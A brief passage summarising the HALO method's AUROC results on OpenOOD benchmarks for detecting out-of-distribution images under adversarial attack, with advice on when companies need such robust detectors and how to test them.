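On the OpenOOD datasets, HALO's average AUROC was 3.15 points higher than the next best method's on unaltered images. The lead was 8.99 points when the attacker altered known images, 6.79 when the attacker altered unknown ones, and 5.44 when the attacker altered both. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compare HALO mainly with other methods designed to resist attacks, so it may not beat ordinary OE on unaltered images. A company whose users have no reason to deceive the detector can probably do without this protection. A company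 that screens uploads for banned material should test its detector before release with attacks on both known and unknown images, aimed at the score that the deployed system will use.
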